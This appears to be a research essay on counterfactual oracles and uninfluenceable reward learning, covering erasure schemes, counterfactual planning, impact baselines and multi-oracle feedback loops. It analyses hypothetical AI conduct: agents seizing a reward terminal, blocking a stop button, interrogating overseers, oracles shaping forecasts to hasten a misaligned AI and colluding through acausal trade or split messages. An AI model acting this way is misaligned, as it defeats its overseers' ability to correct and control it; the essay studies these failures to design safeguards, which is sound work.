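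They also prove that an agent with an unriggable method behaves just like one with some uninfluenceable method, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the matching goals can be strange. In the example where the parents answer independently, one matching method assigns the goal 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to a child whose parents would both say "banker". The goals have the right average over the possible families, but no parent ever recommended this one.

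Their remedy turns any method of learning a goal into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a baseline policy. For each possible environment, the agent works out what would have happened under that policy and which goal the original method would then have produced. That becomes the goal for that environment:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | baseline policy, μ) · P(R | h), summing over all histories h

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent actually does. Like the 3.4 in the rating example, the environment μ is the background fact that the two worlds share.

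### The parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a grid of 12 squares, with a pile of money next to the agent's starting point on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move loses 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers. The counterfactual agent's baseline policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. They trained each agent by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will bring in each situation, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup.

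| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each independently says either | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, but could say either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know in advance what the parents will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and gets 10 − 0.1. The standard agent's goal becomes banking only after it has asked, so it takes five moves instead of one, walking to the mother and back even though it already knows her answer.

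When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. If it asks, its goal becomes medicine, which earns little reward. If it doesn't, its goal is still half banking, so it takes the money and credits itself with 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for moving. By the goal either parent would have given it, it scores −0.1.

If the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when measured by his answer. But the mother disagrees with him half the time, and in those cases the agent scores −0.3 when measured by hers, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and do equally well.

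The results are good evidence that influenceable learning produces the predicted behaviour even in a tiny world with a simple algorithm. They are weaker evidence on whether the counterfactual goal is the right one. The mother's answer counts as correct because the baseline policy visits her, so a different baseline would have changed the true scores as well. The experimenters also told the agents which families were possible and how likely each one was, so the counterfactual agent did not have to do the hard part of the computation. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, outside a grid, somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent".

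### Erasing the answer only in the plan

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) builds the counterfactual into the agent's planning. The agent plans with a model of the world that the designer has deliberately made different from reality in some respect. It finds the action that would get the most reward in the model, then takes that action in the real world.

For an oracle, the difference is that people in the model always see a blank screen. When asked for a company's profit next year, the oracle predicts the profit in a world where its screen stays blank, and chooses the answer that would score best there. People in the real world read every answer, so they lose none to erasure.

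But if the screen never actually goes blank, the oracle has no records of what people do when it does. Armstrong's random erasures supply such records, and Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration, in which an agent tries unusual actions to learn their effects. Holtman also suggests instead using records from days when people received an answer to an unrelated question, such as one about rainfall. People learned as little about the company from that answer as they would have from a blank screen, so these records can show how the company does when nobody has a forecast of its profit. This seems workable when many unrelated questions are available, though the rainfall answer may affect the company in some other way.

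The same method produces an agent that its owners can still correct. Suppose the owners enter its reward function at a terminal, and the current function rewards making paperclips. The agent can use a step to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step from then on. If it plans with an accurate model of the terminal, its best plan is to enter the new function, even if it must fight the owners for the terminal with only a 1% chance of winning. Holtman changes the model so that the function currently in the terminal sets all future rewards. Entering a new one then gains the agent nothing, so it makes paperclips. If the owners later enter a different function, the agent plans with that one from then on.

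This removes the direct incentive to seize the terminal, but indirect ones can remain. Holtman gives the example of an agent that plans using a model in which its stop button has no effect on it. The agent might plan to make more paperclips by threatening people until they help. People in the model give in to threats more readily if they cannot reach the button, so the best plan may include blocking access to it. The agent would then do the same in the real world, where the button works.

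### The remaining incentive to extract information

An agent that cannot influence its counterfactual goal may still use undesirable means to learn what that goal is. Even with a well-chosen baseline policy and an accurate model, the agent does not know the goal and can earn more reward by finding it out sooner. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the overseer to learn their preferences.

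The grid example shows roughly how strong this incentive is. When the parents answer independently, the counterfactual agent gets an average reward of 4.9 if it goes straight for the money without asking anyone. If it knew the mother's answer from the start, it would average 5.4. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, and the agent loses 0.4 to the extra moves needed to get it. If the reward for medicine were also 10, the answer would be worth 5, or 50 moves. This calculation leaves out the burden on the mother. If she were reluctant to talk, the agent would gain by pestering her as long as each attempt reduced its reward by less than the answer was worth.

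The scheme offers some protection, because the agent judges what actually happens, including any interrogation, by the goal the overseer would have given it. An overseer who hates interrogation would presumably have set a goal that penalises it. But the agent decides whether to interrogate before it knows the goal, so it will hold back only if it already thinks a penalty is likely enough to outweigh the value of what it would learn.

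## Which untouched world is meant

As in the bakery example, "the world that the agent did not influence" can mean several worlds. A designer has to choose one, and the choice affects what the agent learns and whether anyone can check its forecasts.

### Sampled and computed worlds

Each of Armstrong's random erasures gives a sample of an untouched world. Nobody has to describe that world beforehand, because it actually happens and the company's accounts record the result.

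A computed counterfactual comes from a model. In Holtman's design, the oracle's screen goes blank only in its planning model, so the oracle forecasts the profit for a year that never takes place, and no accounts can show that the forecast was wrong. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training may then favour a version of the counterfactual world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate. For instance, an oracle might assume that a company always repeats last year's profit if nobody reads a forecast about it.

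Sampling also can't settle individual cases. Once Alice has read a forecast, nobody can learn what the company would have made if she hadn't. The erased answers show the oracle's average accuracy in the sampled cases, and any claim about Alice's case depends on how closely it resembles them.

### Hiding an answer at random

Alice wants to know what the profit would be if somebody hid the answer, whatever else was going on. Pearl writes this as an intervention, do(E), which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The oracle learns from something slightly different, namely the cases in which the answer happened to be hidden. The expected profit is the same in both,

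E(F | E) = E(F | do(E))

if nothing that affects the profit also affects the draw. A good random number generator meets this condition.

If erasure isn't random, the days on which an oracle is scored may not be representative. Suppose a shop takes £1,000 on an ordinary day and £200 on a stormy one, and one day in ten is stormy. The designer treats network failures as erasure events, and the network fails only in storms. Only erased forecasts are scored, so an oracle that can't see the weather learns to forecast £200 every day. Random erasure would have taught it to forecast 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = £920. An oracle that can see the weather would learn what the shop takes in storms, but it would never be scored on fair days, when people read most of its forecasts. Letting Alice choose which answers to erase would cause a similar bias, because she would give up the ones she needed least.

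A random draw also can't stop people from reacting when the AI or its answer is missing. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares the actual world with one where the AI never started. To give that world a real chance of occurring, Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. They concede that people who were almost certain the AI would start would doubt their estimates when it didn't, and would probably try again, so the AI would soon be running in that world too. Armstrong's oracle does better if its users know about the draw, because a missing answer then gives them no reason for alarm.

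### Supposing that something did not happen

If no draw hides the answer, the designer has to decide what "if nobody had read it" means. The designer can intervene, which means changing one thing and working out the effects. Another option is to condition, which means adding the supposition to everything already known and finding the most likely explanation of the whole. A third approach, best known in the philosopher David Lewis's version, is to consider what is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where the supposition holds.

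*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* compares these approaches using a courtroom case. A juror in the murder trial of a man named RM hears a journalist blurt out that RM took part in a street brawl. The judge tells the jury to act as if the journalist hadn't said it. The juror has also seen RM's gang tattoo and knows that the whole gang was in the brawl.

A juror who conditions on "no brawl" keeps all these observations and has to explain them. Perhaps somebody tattooed RM on the defendant while he slept, and a conspiracy arranged the remarks in court. But conspirators would have no need to frame him if he were guilty, so the juror now has a reason to acquit, which the judge did not intend.

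An intervention cuts the brawl off from its causes, so the tattoo no longer needs a special explanation: RM belongs to the gang and happened to miss this fight. The post's version still includes the conspiracy, because the journalist's remark is an effect of the brawl and the juror still remembers hearing it. Pearl's full three-step method avoids this by using the remark as evidence of what really happened, then predicting what the journalist would have said without a brawl, presumably nothing.

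Even the three steps require knowing which way the causal arrows run. If gang membership drew RM into the brawl, he is still a member in the world without the brawl. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, he is not a member in that world and has no tattoo. A juror who distrusts gang members could reach a different verdict in each case, although the evidence in court fits both.

In the post's nearest world, the remarks, the gang membership and the tattoo are all absent. Whether that world is nearer than one where a gang member missed a fight depends on how distance is measured, which the post doesn't specify. Lewis preferred worlds that match ours until shortly before the supposed event, so his approach would usually give nearly the same answer as an intervention.

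The oracle's case has the same ambiguity. Suppose Alice is the company's finance director. If all we know is that she didn't read the forecast, we might infer that she was off sick, and her absence could reduce the profit. An intervention blanks her screen and leaves her at her desk. The nearest world might be one where she never asked the oracle, which would matter if her colleagues took her question as a sign of trouble.

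The post concludes that how we read a supposition should depend on why we are making it. The judge wants a fair trial. A designer wants the agent to gain nothing from influencing people, which is a good reason to intervene only on the channel that carries the influence, such as Alice's screen.

### Four worlds without the oracle's influence

An intervention still needs a target. Rubi and Johannes discuss several targets for an oracle, which differ mostly in what people in the imagined world would do next.

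Hiding the answer changes the least, and Armstrong's draw already provides a way to train for it. But people in that world still want the answer and still have an oracle, so they may rephrase the question and ask again. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), another version of the paper with the 26 companies, gives an example with two oracles. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected profit when its own answer is hidden. If people then read the second oracle's answer, that profit includes the second oracle's influence. Alice wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit when both answers are hidden.

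If the oracle had never existed, people who wanted an oracle's opinion on an important question would probably have built another and asked that one. Forecasting such a world means forecasting the effect of the substitute's answer, and the substitute may reason the same way about a substitute of its own. Rubi and Johannes argue that this chain can end at a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. The designer chose a counterfactual to avoid such self-fulfilling forecasts.

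Records from before the oracle existed describe a world without it, but training on them can't determine whether the oracle will include its own effect in its forecasts or leave it out. No outcome in the records depended on its forecasts, so both kinds of oracle fit them equally well. The records also end when people start using the oracle, so forecasts of a world without it have to extrapolate further every year.

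A designer can rule out substitutes by supposing that nobody could build an oracle. No random draw can produce such a world, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for it. It would also be very different from ours. They suggest that a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle. Trading programs already make self-fulfilling forecasts, and people do the same unaided in asset bubbles. Excluding everything that makes forecasts is not feasible, and any narrower rule would be somewhat arbitrary.

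One commenter on their post proposed a milder law of nature, under which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People would have no reason to build a second oracle, and the world would otherwise be more like ours. Another commenter thought that a supposition about all oracles, instead of this one, would need something like a logical counterfactual, which supposes that a calculation came out differently. There is no agreed method for reasoning about logical counterfactuals. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a theory of rational choice because its proponents ask what would happen if a mathematical function that in fact outputs A had output B, but don't explain how to compute probabilities under that supposition. A law that only stopped people reading the answers might avoid this difficulty, because it would leave the calculations unchanged. It would still be odd for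 people in that world to keep putting questions to machines whose answers they could never see.

The last candidate puts a simple predictor with fixed outputs in the oracle's place. People there do get an answer, so they have less reason to look for another. The company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. If the stand-in always outputs 8, the company makes 9 in the imagined world, so the oracle forecasts 9. When people read that forecast, the company really makes 9.6. The oracle is wrong by 0.6, compared with 1.8 when it forecasts for a world with no answer. A bad stand-in is worse than no answer. If it always output 0, the oracle would forecast 4.2 and the company would make 6.72, an error of 2.52.

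A variant of Armstrong's draw could sample this world. On the occasions the draw selects, people would see the stand-in's answer, and the scorer would compare the oracle's hidden answer with what happened. Users would lose less than under erasure, because they would get a rough answer instead of none.

### How far back the worlds separate

Each of these worlds also needs a time at which it splits from the real one. If the split comes just before the agent's latest output, the overseer in the imagined world has already read everything the agent produced earlier.

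Suppose each covering letter an agent writes makes its overseer permanently 0.1 points more generous. After ten letters, the overseer rates every plan one point too high. A counterfactual that removes only the eleventh letter still includes that extra point. An agent that values only its present reward has no reason to write letters to make the overseer more generous later, but one that also values later rewards gains 0.1 points on every future plan from each letter.

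An early split removes the lasting effect, but the overseer it produces may know nothing about the case. If the bakery bought its oven on the AI adviser's recommendation, the imagined bakery has no oven, so its owner has no opinion about whether to repair it.

A juror who personally watched RM plan the brawl can hardly imagine that it didn't happen, so the courtroom post proposes reasoning as a juror without inside knowledge would. The bakery owner could likewise ask an accountant who has never read the adviser's reports to judge the present bakery. That accountant knows about the oven and has no history with the adviser, and no single date of separation provides both. This removes the adviser's influence on the person judging, but not its influence on the bakery.

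### What side-effect penalties showed about doing nothing

Researchers have tested different dates in work on side-effect penalties, which discourage an agent from changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. The agent receives

r − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

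If the baseline is the starting state, any change counts against the agent, even one that somebody else causes. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent could reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi, but under two of the three distance measures it took the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi can't return to its starting state.

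Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in a second grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a change. Under five of the eight versions of the distance measure, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

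The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It avoids both faults, but a split this late has the same weakness as the counterfactual that removes only the latest letter. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, its fall is part of the baseline, so the breakage counts as something that would have happened anyway.

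Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase then breaks in one and stays whole in the other, and the agent is penalised for dropping it. But the agent still has no reason to undo an effect already set in motion. In Krakovna's examples, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping gains nothing by closing it, and a car that has accelerated will by default continue towards a red light and a pedestrian.

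An earlier split would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also to reverse much older changes. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing them can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on them.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that splitting the two worlds earlier doesn't help if the agent took over the wheel while the car was already moving. The paper also distinguishes an agent that does nothing from one that nobody deployed, because an agent's mere presence can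 affect its surroundings. It concludes that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent close the door without encouraging it to put the vase back. A commenter on Vika's post suggested training a "dumber" policy as the baseline, which could at least keep the car on the road.

Only some of these lessons apply to counterfactual evaluation. An agent puts the vase back, or holds people's opinions in place, because it is penalised for departing from the baseline. An oracle scored only in the imagined world has no such incentive. The faults in the baseline itself do carry over. If the imagined world splits from the actual one late, it includes the results of what the agent did earlier. A world where the agent suddenly stops may also be in crisis. For example, an owner whose adviser fell silent halfway through a kitchen rebuild would have different priorities than usual.

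The grid experiments are good evidence that the choice of baseline changes agents' behaviour. They provide little evidence about whether anyone can compute the baseline outside a grid, because the agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing.

### How the baseline policy sets the goal

For an agent that learns its goal, the baseline policy can decide what the goal is. In the grid where a child asks its parents about a career, Armstrong and colleagues chose a baseline policy of walking to the mother. Suppose that she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The same construction gives a different result for each baseline policy:

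| Baseline policy | Resulting goal | Agent's best action | Reward by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the mother | Banker | Take the money | 9.9 |
| Walk to the father | Doctor | Take the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Ask neither | Half banker, half doctor | Take the money | 4.9 |

The construction works with any fixed policy, so all three make the learning uninfluenceable, and this property can't be used to choose between them. The choice affects which agent appears to misbehave. The standard agent that asked the nearer father scored badly when the parents answered independently, but the same behaviour would have been optimal if the baseline policy had been to visit him.

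Doing nothing is a poor baseline here too. If the baseline policy stood still in the grid with rocks and diamonds, the overseer in the imagined world would never correct the faulty reward function, so the counterfactual agent would collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues chose a baseline policy that goes to the overseer. It works because the designers already know the overseer is the right person to ask.

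The instruction to maximise the reward that would have been in an envelope "if we had not turned you on" has a similar weakness. If people put a reward in the envelope only when there is an agent to instruct, the envelope would have been empty.

### Who chooses, and whether a rough choice is enough

In all these examples, the designer chooses the channel to cut, the direction of the arrows, the date, the stand-in and the baseline policy. The protection fails if the agent can affect any of these choices. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting an oracle control which stand-in replaces it.

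The company example shows why. Under the scoring rule 2oF − o², an oracle that can predict the profit F exactly gets its best score, F², by forecasting F. It therefore gains from anything that makes F larger. A stand-in that forecasts 8 leads to a profit of 9 and a score of 81, while one that forecasts 100 leads to a profit of 64.2 and a score of about 4,122. Under the rule −(F − o)², the oracle would instead score best with whichever stand-in made the profit easiest to predict.

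An agent might also affect the choice of baseline indirectly. If the designer trains a "dumber" baseline policy on records of the agent's behaviour, the agent can influence its future baseline by how it behaves now. The designer can prevent this by fixing the baseline before the agent produces anything and not revising it in response to what the agent does.

This suggests that the counterfactual may not need a precise definition, as long as it is fixed. If the aim is to stop the agent gaining from influence, the only requirement is that its actions cannot change the imagined world. The result from Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since it holds for both sensible and silly baseline policies.

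Armstrong and Levinstein make a similar case for their penalty. They would describe the world with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they argue that these don't need perfect definitions. The closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. Without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but the worlds with and without the AI could still be compared.

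The reply seems right about incentives, but it doesn't show that the agent will do what anyone wanted. Visiting the mother and visiting the father are both fixed policies, yet they send the agent to opposite sides of the grid. How much a rough choice matters depends on what the counterfactual is for. If it supplies a forecast, the error may be modest, like the 0.6 or 1.8 for the company, and people can measure it when the real profit comes in. If it supplies the agent's goal, a careless choice can leave the agent collecting rocks when the overseer wanted diamonds. Random erasure depends least on the reply, because the designer only has to specify who must not see the answer and for how long.

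## How influence returns through other AI systems and repeated questions

Random erasure hides only one answer from Alice. She may still read other answers to the same question, from other AI systems or from the same oracle asked again. If those answers affect the company's profit, the oracle is scored on an outcome that forecasts have influenced.

### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose Alice has a backup oracle and consults it whenever the draw erases the main oracle's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the main oracle's best answer then accounts for the effect of the backup's forecast.

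In the earlier example, the company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. If Alice would give up after a second erasure, the backup oracle forecasts 6. When she turns to the backup, she nearly always gets to read that forecast, and the company then makes 7.8. The main oracle therefore forecasts about 7.8 every time, even though Alice needs the backup only once in a hundred questions. If she instead keeps asking oracles until she can read an answer, each oracle is in the same position as the next, and they all forecast 10.5. This is the fixed point of the profit rule, the self-consistent forecast that Armstrong designed erasure to avoid.

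Rubi and Johannes expect people to do much the same thing by rewording a question or breaking it into parts. Suppose Alice asks one question in ten wordings, and each answer has a separate 1% chance of being withheld. The chance that all ten are withheld is 1 in 10²⁰, so almost every score comes from a case where she read at least one of the other answers.

Rewording the question is riskier than using a backup, because the same neural network gives all ten answers. Suppose a bank will fail only if depositors read a forecast of its failure and withdraw their money. A network that leans towards forecasting failure gives that answer to all ten wordings. Depositors read nine of the answers, the bank fails, and the hidden tenth answer gets full marks. Training then strengthens whatever made the network forecast failure.

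Alice can avoid this by using one draw for all versions of a question and, if she loses the answers, waiting for the outcome. This takes little effort, but she has to recognise which questions are versions of each other. For example, forecasts of sales and costs together reveal the profit, so they amount to a version of a question about profit.

### Two oracles that each ignore their own forecast

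Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each own a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. The same situation can arise with the profit rule. Two AI companies each publish a forecast of one firm's profit, made by oracle A and oracle B. When the draw hides A's forecast, B's is almost certainly public, and the reverse is true for B. Each oracle's best answer is therefore

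4.2 + 0.6 × the other's forecast

Suppose A starts by forecasting 6, as if it were the only oracle. B's best answer to 6 is 7.8, A's best answer to 7.8 is 8.88, and B's best answer to that is 9.53. Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5, where both forecasts stop changing. If the two draws are independent and each erases 1% of answers, they occasionally hide both forecasts, which lowers the final figure only to 10.39.

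If both companies keep training their oracles on erased forecasts, each network learns to match the profits it observes, which already reflect the other network's published forecasts. This happens even if the oracles don't reason about each other.

The profit rule has only one fixed point, 10.5, where the public forecasts are accurate and the result looks harmless. The bank has two, survival and failure. A lone counterfactual oracle has to forecast survival, because nobody withdraws money without a forecast to read. With two oracles, failure is also stable. If both forecast failure and the draw hides A's forecast, depositors read B's and withdraw, which makes A right. Neither oracle gains by moving the pair to this outcome, because its own forecast never affects the outcome on which it is scored. Which outcome they reach depends on where they start, and nothing in the design favours survival.

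The effect shrinks if few people use the other oracle. If only a tenth of the firm's investors see the other forecast and respond to it, each oracle settles at 6.19 instead of 10.5.

Some forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction. Suppose a road carries 10 cars a minute if nobody reads a traffic forecast and 20 − 1.2p if drivers read a forecast of p, because a forecast of heavy traffic sends them elsewhere. If two oracles take turns giving their best answer to each other's latest forecast, their forecasts run 10, 8, 10.4, 7.5, 11.0, 6.8, with growing swings. If each new forecast moves only halfway to the best answer, the forecasts settle close to the fixed point of 9.1 within two steps.

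*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies groups of forecasters, such as hedge funds, whose predictions jointly change what they predict. It proves that a group settles at a stable point if every member updates cautiously enough. But for any fixed speed of learning, the forecasts can become chaotic if the group's total influence is large enough, so that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Adding members increases the total influence, so in some settings any fixed speed of learning, however cautious, becomes chaotic once the group is large enough. These forecasters learn from the effects of their own predictions, which a counterfactual oracle does not. But in a group of a hundred equally influential oracles, ignoring its own forecast removes only 1% of the group's influence on what an oracle observes, so the result probably still applies.

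### Forecasting models that make the same mistakes

People already consult several AI forecasters at once, and the forecasts are often nearly interchangeable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the usual range for two human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some models may have seen the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions where this was likely. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

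Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions, using a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and choosing the best team without it lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other model could take its place. Excluding Grok 4, whose forecasts were less like the rest, lowered the score by about 1.7 points.

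This is a problem for erasure, because if Alice loses GPT-5's forecast and reads Gemini's, she learns nearly the same thing, and the firm's year goes nearly the same way as if she had lost nothing. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on test questions and on rating CVs, and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

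Some forces work in the other direction. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a formula to combine the forecasts of 15 models. A model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was. People who combine forecasts well therefore have a reason to look for unusual models, and hiding such a model's forecast removes more information. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also reports that forecasting agents herd less when each gets different evidence.

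Similar forecasts cause a feedback loop only if people act on them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Spiro tested whether human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions, all open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, had moved towards what AI models would predict. They had, but no more than the arrival of real information would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to copy them.

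Financial markets are a more likely place for a loop, because traders act on forecasts quickly and their trades move the prices being forecast. In a November 2026 speech reported in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that relying on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour. European Central Bank research from the same month found that using the same AI technology could expose firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Both warnings concern a mechanism, and neither measures a loop between forecasts. But the two-oracle problem requires only several similar forecasters, readers who act on their forecasts and continued training on the results, and financial markets have all three.

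### A future AI that rewards oracles for hastening it

A more speculative argument came out of an exchange between Armstrong, Dai and a commenter called cousin_it. It concerns a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, that doesn't exist when the oracle answers.

Suppose that on 1 January an oracle forecasts a price for 31 January, and that a misaligned AI will take control of the world on 20 January even if no one reads the forecast. If the draw erases the forecast, the AI has eleven days to make the price match it, or to take over the scorer and award full marks. The AI might do this only for an oracle whose answer, if people had read it, would have led them to build the AI sooner, say by 10 January. An oracle that expects this reward has a reason to give such an answer. A long and detailed forecast may leave room for it with little loss of accuracy.

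The process can then repeat. Suppose another oracle made a forecast on 15 December for 14 January. The misaligned AI now arrives before the outcome of that forecast is known, so this oracle could earn the same reward by bringing the AI's arrival forward again. As long as the forecasts overlap, each step in the chain makes the AI arrive earlier. Armstrong concluded that the chain can hasten a misaligned AI but cannot create one, because it has to start from an AI that would have appeared even if every oracle had been honest.

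The weak point is the AI's reason to pay the oracle. By the time it can pay, the draw has already erased the forecast, so the payment can't make the AI arrive any earlier in its own world. Dai noted that the AI would have to be one that pays in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a perfectly reliable predictor that tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. But before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average.

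LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* compares how agents respond under different theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, the agent refuses to pay. It also refuses under evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the action is evidence for. Under updateless decision theory the agent pays, because it follows the policy that would have been best to choose before the coin landed.

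In the oracle's case, the erasure draw corresponds to the coin toss. An updateless AI might reward the oracle in the world where the answer is erased, because the same policy brings the AI into being sooner in the world where people read the answer. This policy is more attractive when erasure is rare. With a 1% draw, release is 99 times as likely as erasure, so the policy is worthwhile if arriving early is worth more than 1/99 of what the AI gives up to provide the reward. An AI that follows causal decision theory would not reward the oracle, and the chain would fail. The oracle needs no unusual decision theory, because its answer would directly cause its reward.

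The argument also assumes that the misaligned AI arrives before the forecast comes due, and that the oracle can predict how the AI will behave and write an answer that persuades people to build that AI. Ordinary training on past forecasts would not teach an oracle to do this, because no such AI has ever rewarded one. The oracle would have to work out the possibility by itself and care enough about its score to act on it.

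### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

Two counterfactual oracles could get a similar result without relying on an AI that pays for events in another world. Each would have to include in its answer something that leads people to build an AI designed to reward the other oracle. If their draws are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| | B's answer released | B's answer erased |
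|---|---|---|
| A's answer released | Both rewards are 0 | People read A's answer, and the AI they build rewards B |
| A's answer erased | People read B's answer, and the AI they build rewards A | Both oracles get ordinary scores for accuracy |

A's answer never raises A's own reward, so A gains only if B does its part. The oracles can't negotiate, but each might reason that a similar system facing the same choice will choose the same way, and so expect the other to cooperate if it does. Researchers call this kind of bargain acausal trade. It could create a misaligned AI that would otherwise never have existed, which makes it worse than the chain in that respect.

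Making one oracle follow causal decision theory does not fully prevent it from giving harmful answers. Armstrong describes a case where oracle B commits itself to the harmful answer, and the AI that results will reward oracle A only if A gave a harmful answer too. If A can predict this, causal decision theory favours the harmful answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a simpler form of collusion among oracles that may give only very short answers, which are scored after people read them. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and one oracle supplies the first five bits of the answer and another the last five. If nobody can check either half separately, the two halves could form a dangerous message that neither oracle could have sent alone. Both oracles gain in the world where people read the message, so they need no bargain across worlds. The safeguard is to check and reward the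 first half before asking for the second.

Acausal trade requires much more of the oracles than the feedback loop does. Models with a 0.77 error correlation clearly make similar forecasts, which is weak evidence that they would make similar choices. The correlation is not evidence that they would reason about each other's choices, let alone that they could bring about a new AI through a profit forecast.

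### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to erase overlapping forecasts together. Armstrong suggests that each oracle should answer as if the draw had hidden its own forecast and every other forecast published before the outcome is known. With a shared draw, both oracles in the profit example forecast 6, the bank survives, and neither the chain nor the trade can work. A company can do this for its own models, but it can't make its competitors join, and someone has to decide which systems count as oracles.

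A shared draw also produces fewer independent training examples. If oracles publish year-long forecasts every day, each forecast overlaps with the next, so one draw would have to cover all of them indefinitely. Even if a yearly break separated the forecasts into batches, a draw with a 1% chance of hiding each batch would hide one per century on average. Supposing that all the forecasts were hidden, without ever hiding them, avoids the wait but leaves nothing to check the answers against.

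cousin_it proposed pausing instead. After an oracle loses a 30-day forecast, nobody uses any oracle for 30 days. For an oracle that answers 20 questions a day with a 1% draw, an erasure comes about every five days, so it would be available for roughly one day in seven. Making erasure rarer shortens the pauses but slows learning.

Very short forecast horizons weaken the chain because a misaligned AI would have to take over and reward the oracle within, say, a few minutes. But they also rule out long-range forecasts, including the forecasts of profit a year ahead that made forecast-based rewards attractive. Short horizons also do little about the feedback loop, since traders can react to a forecast within seconds.

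Another way to break the chain is to agree on a date that no forecast may cross. If that date is 1 January, an oracle can't forecast March profits in November, and by late December it can forecast only a few days ahead. No AI that arrives after the date can reward an oracle that answered before then. But everyone who runs an oracle has to observe the date, and it doesn't protect against a misaligned AI that arrives earlier.

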